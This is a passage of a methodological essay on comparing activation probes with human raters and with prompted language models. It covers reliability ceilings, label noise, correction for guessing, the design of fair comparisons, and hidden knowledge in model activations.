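R = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

For the story-analogy dataset, Cheng and colleagues had five people rate each pair. Agreement on relations was 0.42 on Fleiss's kappa, a version of kappa for several raters. They calculated kappa after reducing the ratings to two categories, but it can serve as a rough value for r:

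| People per pair | Reliability | Highest possible correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| 20 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

A probe can agree with a person more closely than another person does. Two individuals' ratings correlate at only 0.42 here because both contain errors. A perfect probe would reach 0.65 with one person's ratings, because only that person's ratings would contain errors. Cheng and colleagues list the correlation between experts and the crowd, 0.70 for relations, as human performance. A probe that reached 0.80 would exceed this figure but still be below the limit of 0.89. It might do better than the experts only because it was trained on the crowd's ratings and they were not.

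The experts may have rated something slightly different from the crowd. On a set of 80 pairs, each expert's ratings of relations had a correlation of 0.89 to 0.95 with the average of the other experts' ratings. If noise were the only source of disagreement, ratings this consistent should have a correlation of a little over 0.8 with the crowd's, but the correlation was 0.70. The limit √R therefore applies only to ratings from the same group of people, and a probe that reaches it may share that group's biases.

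Yes-or-no labels have a similar limit. If a share e of the test labels is wrong, and these errors have nothing to do with the probe's own, a probe with true accuracy a will have a

measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

If 10 per cent of the labels are wrong at random, a perfect probe scores 90 per cent and a probe that is right 90 per cent of the time scores 82 per cent. But if the wrong labels follow a pattern, a probe trained on labels from the same source can learn the pattern and score higher.

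McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, acknowledge this risk. Their probes detect conversations in which a language model's reply could have serious consequences. The language model GPT-4o labelled both the training and the test data, so the probes may have learned to detect what GPT-4o labels "high-stakes". To check the labels, members of the research team rated 20 conversations from each of six test sets, with two people per conversation. The raters agreed with each other 77.6 per cent of the time and with GPT-4o 86.7 per cent of the time.

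People agree more with GPT-4o than with each other, a pattern that independent errors would produce. If each person differs from GPT-4o's label 13.3 per cent of the time, independently of the other, two people will agree on 0.867² + 0.133² = 77 per cent of the conversations. The 77.6 per cent agreement between people is therefore not an upper limit on how often a probe can match the labels. The human check supports the labels, but it is small, and the team had already removed conversations that GPT-4o marked as ambiguous.

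### Correcting for guessing

In Cheng and colleagues' multiple-choice test, people chose the analogous story 85.7 per cent of the time. The best language model the researchers tested in 2023, FlanT5-xxl, reached 48.0 per cent. Lee and colleagues' probes, which used the same dataset, told analogous pairs from distractor pairs with an average accuracy of 82.9 per cent. The human and probe scores are not directly comparable, because guessing would give 25 per cent with the test's four options and 50 per cent with the probes' two classes.

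The usual correction assumes that people know the answer to a share k of the questions and guess on the rest. If a guess is right with probability c, then

accuracy = k + (1 − k)c

and solving for k gives

k = (accuracy − c) / (1 − c)

| | Accuracy | Chance | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 85.7% | 25% | 81% |
| FlanT5-xxl | 48.0% | 25% | 31% |
| Probes on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 82.9% | 50% | 66% |

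By this calculation, people are 15 points ahead of the probes. But the correction assumes that anyone who doesn't know the answer picks at random from all four options, and Cheng and colleagues' results for language models contradict this. Two of the three wrong options were randomly chosen stories, so guessing would pick one of them half the time. FlanT5-xxl chose them in only 17.4 per cent of its answers and ChatGPT in 8.1 per cent. If people also rule out the random stories and guess between the other two options, chance is 50 per cent, and their corrected score falls from 81 to 71 per cent.

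The tasks also differed, because a probe judges one pair of stories at a time, while people see all the candidates and can compare them. To estimate how much comparing would help a probe, suppose its scores for analogues and distractors follow normal distributions with the same spread, and the two scores for a source story vary independently. An accuracy of 82.9 per cent then means the two averages are 1.9 standard deviations apart. The analogue would score higher than the distractor in about 91 per cent of the questions, which gives a corrected score of 82 per cent.

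So the probes could be 15 points behind people or 11 points ahead, depending on the assumptions. Only a test of people and probes in the same format can show which is better.

### Why equal scores would not show equal understanding

Even when the test format is the same, a probe has an advantage over people because it trains on labelled examples from the dataset. Lee and colleagues trained each of their probes on 576 labelled texts. People in such tests usually get only instructions and perhaps a few examples. A probe can learn cues such as noun overlap from the labels, which someone who reads only the instructions has no chance to do.

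Equal averages can also hide different errors. Suppose a person and a probe each judge 80 of 100 texts correctly. If their errors were unrelated, we would expect both to be right on 64 texts and both wrong on 4, so they would match on 68. The correction for guessing also works here, with the expected matches as chance:

(observed matches − expected matches) / (1 − expected matches)

If they match on 68 texts, the result is 0, and we can't infer from their equal scores whether the same texts are hard for both. If they match on 90, the result is (0.90 − 0.68)/0.32 = 0.69, but a shared difficulty such as long sentences could still explain it.

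Unequal scores are just as hard to interpret. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, distinguishes what a system knows (competence) from what it does when tested (performance). Infants stare longer at an object that floats without support, which suggests that they expect it to fall. They still drop their toys, but this may reflect poor motor control rather than missing knowledge about gravity.

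Better tests can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees can't produce human speech, so researchers taught one of them, Nim Chimpsky, sign language. He learned some signs and short phrases but not the grammar.

Like the staring test, a probe is used to look for information that a system's ordinary behaviour may not reveal. But unlike an infant's gaze, a probe is trained on hundreds of labelled examples, so its score depends partly on what that training added. A case study in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) shows that researchers' expectations can also distort the interpretation. Someone who sees an analogy between two stories may too readily assume that a successful probe is responding to that analogy.

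### Designing a fair comparison

Firestone recommends giving machines human limits, giving people machine limits, and fitting the task to each. For example, a probe could be trained on a small number of labelled examples, and people could be made to judge each pair of stories separately.

Many human baselines lack basic information. In *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022) criticise comparisons on a well-known language benchmark for omitting details such as the number of participants and how much they varied. They also mention an image study in which the claim to exceed human performance was based on one person's answers. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, calls for details of how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited, what resources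 they could use, and any differences between their test and the AI's.

For the story analogies, a fair comparison could go like this:

1. Choose 60 pairs of stories, each with a different source story, that the probe has not trained on. Match the analogous and non-analogous pairs for shared nouns and sentence form.
2. Show people the same texts that the model receives, one pair at a time, and have them answer yes or no. Don't allow outside help.
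3. Give people 40 labelled practice pairs with feedback, and train one probe on the same 40. Report a probe trained on all the available data separately.
4. Run a small pilot to check that the instructions are clear. Then recruit people from outside the research team, show the pairs in random order, and include a few easy ones to check attention.
5. Compare people and probe pair by pair.

The third step equalises what people and the model can learn about this particular dataset, though it can't make their experience fully equal, because people have a lifetime of reading and the model has its pre-training.

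The number of participants matters less than it may seem. If m people each judge the same n pairs, the variance of their average accuracy is

V(people)/m + V(pairs)/n + V(rest)/(mn)

where V(people) is how much people differ in ability, V(pairs) is how much the pairs differ in difficulty, and V(rest) is the remaining variation in single answers. Suppose the average accuracy is 86 per cent, with a standard deviation of 8 points between people and 20 points between pairs:

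| People | Pairs of stories | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60 | 3.2 points |
| 200 | 60 | 2.7 points |
| 20 | 240 | 2.2 points |

Increasing the number of people tenfold reduces the standard error less than increasing the number of pairs fourfold. Treating the 1,200 answers in the first row as independent would give a standard error of 1.0 point, which is much too small.

Testing the probe and people on the same pairs removes some of this uncertainty, since a hard pair tends to lower both scores. The probe scores 1 on a pair if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Its lead is the average, over all pairs, of this score minus the share of people who were right. To get a 95 per cent interval, researchers can resample both the people and the pairs with replacement several thousand times, recalculate the lead each time, and take the middle 95 per cent of the results. This interval accounts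 for the variation from using other people and other stories of the same kind, but not for the variation from training the probe on different examples.

### Information that the model does not express

A probe may also be more accurate than the model's own answers. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct chose the analogue over the distractor with the options in both orders on 197 of Lee and colleagues' 360 questions, or 55 per cent. The right correction for chance depends on how the model guesses. It would pass 25 per cent of the questions if it guessed afresh each time, 50 per cent if it picked a story at random and kept to it when the order changed, and none if it always chose the first option.

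If the probes could pick the analogue in about 91 per cent of the questions, as estimated above, they would be far more accurate than the model's own answers. This might mean that the model represents the analogy but fails to use it. Noun overlap could also explain the gap, since it may mislead the model but help a probe.

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) made a more careful comparison of this kind, for factual knowledge, in *Inside-Out*. They tested three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question, added the correct answer if it was missing, and had a language model judge which answers were right. For each question, they measured knowledge as the share of pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer scored higher, which is like an AUC for a single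 question.

Three scores came from the model's output: the probability of generating the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability of replying "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. The fourth came from a linear probe on the activations for the question and answer. The probe did best for every model and every type of question. On average, it beat the best output score by 40 per cent in relative terms, ranging from 14 per cent for Llama to 57 per cent for Gemma.

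One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus whose name resembles that of a BMW engine. The candidate answers formed eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The probe ranked all eight pairs correctly. Ranking by Gemma's probability of generating each answer got three pairs right, and ranking by its probability of replying "True" got five.

In 9 per cent of the questions, the probe scored the correct answer above every wrong one although the model had not produced it in any of 1,000 attempts. Gekhman and colleagues compare this to having a word on the tip of one's tongue. It also limits the probe's practical use, because the probe can't pick an answer the model hasn't produced. Picking the sampled answer with the highest probe score raised accuracy from 21.2 to only 23.7 per cent. When the missing correct answers were added to the candidates, accuracy reached 32.0 per cent.

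These results are good evidence that the three output scores miss information in the activations. They don't establish that every output score would miss it, which Gekhman and colleagues' definition of hidden knowledge requires. The comparison also favours the probe, because only the probe was trained on labelled answers. A fairer comparison would be with a classifier trained on the same labels to combine the three output scores.

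The 9 per cent figure needs another check because the probe may have learned to prefer cleanly written names. Its correct training examples were the model's most likely answers, while the wrong ones came from sampling at high temperature, which makes unusual wording more common. The missing correct answers came from a database and were probably cleanly written too. Adding wrong names from the same database, such as other bus manufacturers, would test for this preference.

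### When the model's own answer is better

McKenzie and colleagues found smaller gaps. They trained their probes on about 8,000 conversations written by GPT-4o and tested them on six other datasets. The design that did best on their development data averages linear scores across all the tokens, using learned weights. They compared it with prompting, where a model reads the conversation and the researchers compare its probabilities of answering "high-stakes" and "low-stakes".

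| AUC | Probe | Prompting the same model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.887 | 0.877 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.916 | 0.929 |

McKenzie and colleagues suggest that probes may be particularly valuable for smaller models, where prompting works less well. The evidence for this is weak. Elsewhere the same paper lists AUCs of 0.916 and 0.970 for prompting these two models, and by those figures prompting does better than the probes on both. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. Prompt wording can also have a large effect, especially on small models, so a better prompt could easily reverse a lead of 0.01.

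Prompting the larger model had a clearer advantage when false alarms had to be rare. When the threshold was set so that 1 per cent of low-stakes conversations set off an alarm, the best prompted model caught 55 per cent of the high-stakes ones and the best probe caught 43 per cent. Probes are still useful in practice because they reuse activations that the model computes anyway and need about a million times less computation to run.

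If prompting beats a probe, the activations may still contain the information. McKenzie and colleagues' probe overtook the prompted Llama-3.3-70B once they added conversations from the same sources as the test data to the probe's training data, so the original training data had limited the probe's performance. The prompted model did not receive the extra examples, so this result doesn't show that probing is the better method.

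Several explanations can account for a gap in either direction, and each calls for a different test:

| Better score | Possible explanation | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | The model has the information but doesn't express it | Try other prompts, or steer along the probe's direction |
| Probe | The probe learned how the labeller uses the term | Put the definition and the same labelled examples in the prompt |
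| Probe | The probe uses a surface cue | Test both on texts in which the cue is misleading |
| Model's answer | The probe had too few or unsuitable examples | Draw a learning curve, then add examples of the test kind |
| Model's answer | The model works out the property only when asked | Record the activations with the question in the prompt and train a new probe |

McKenzie and colleagues' probes read activations from a model that was processing an ordinary conversation, while the prompted model had instructions to judge the stakes. Those instructions can change what the model computes, so the two methods may not be using the same information.

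A probe and a prompted model with similar scores may also make different mistakes. McKenzie and colleagues averaged the probe's score with a second model's for the conversations about which the probe was least certain. The average often worked better than either score alone, even when the second model was a small fine-tuned Gemma model that did worse than the probe when used by itself. Averaging would not have helped if the two had misjudged the same conversations in the same way.
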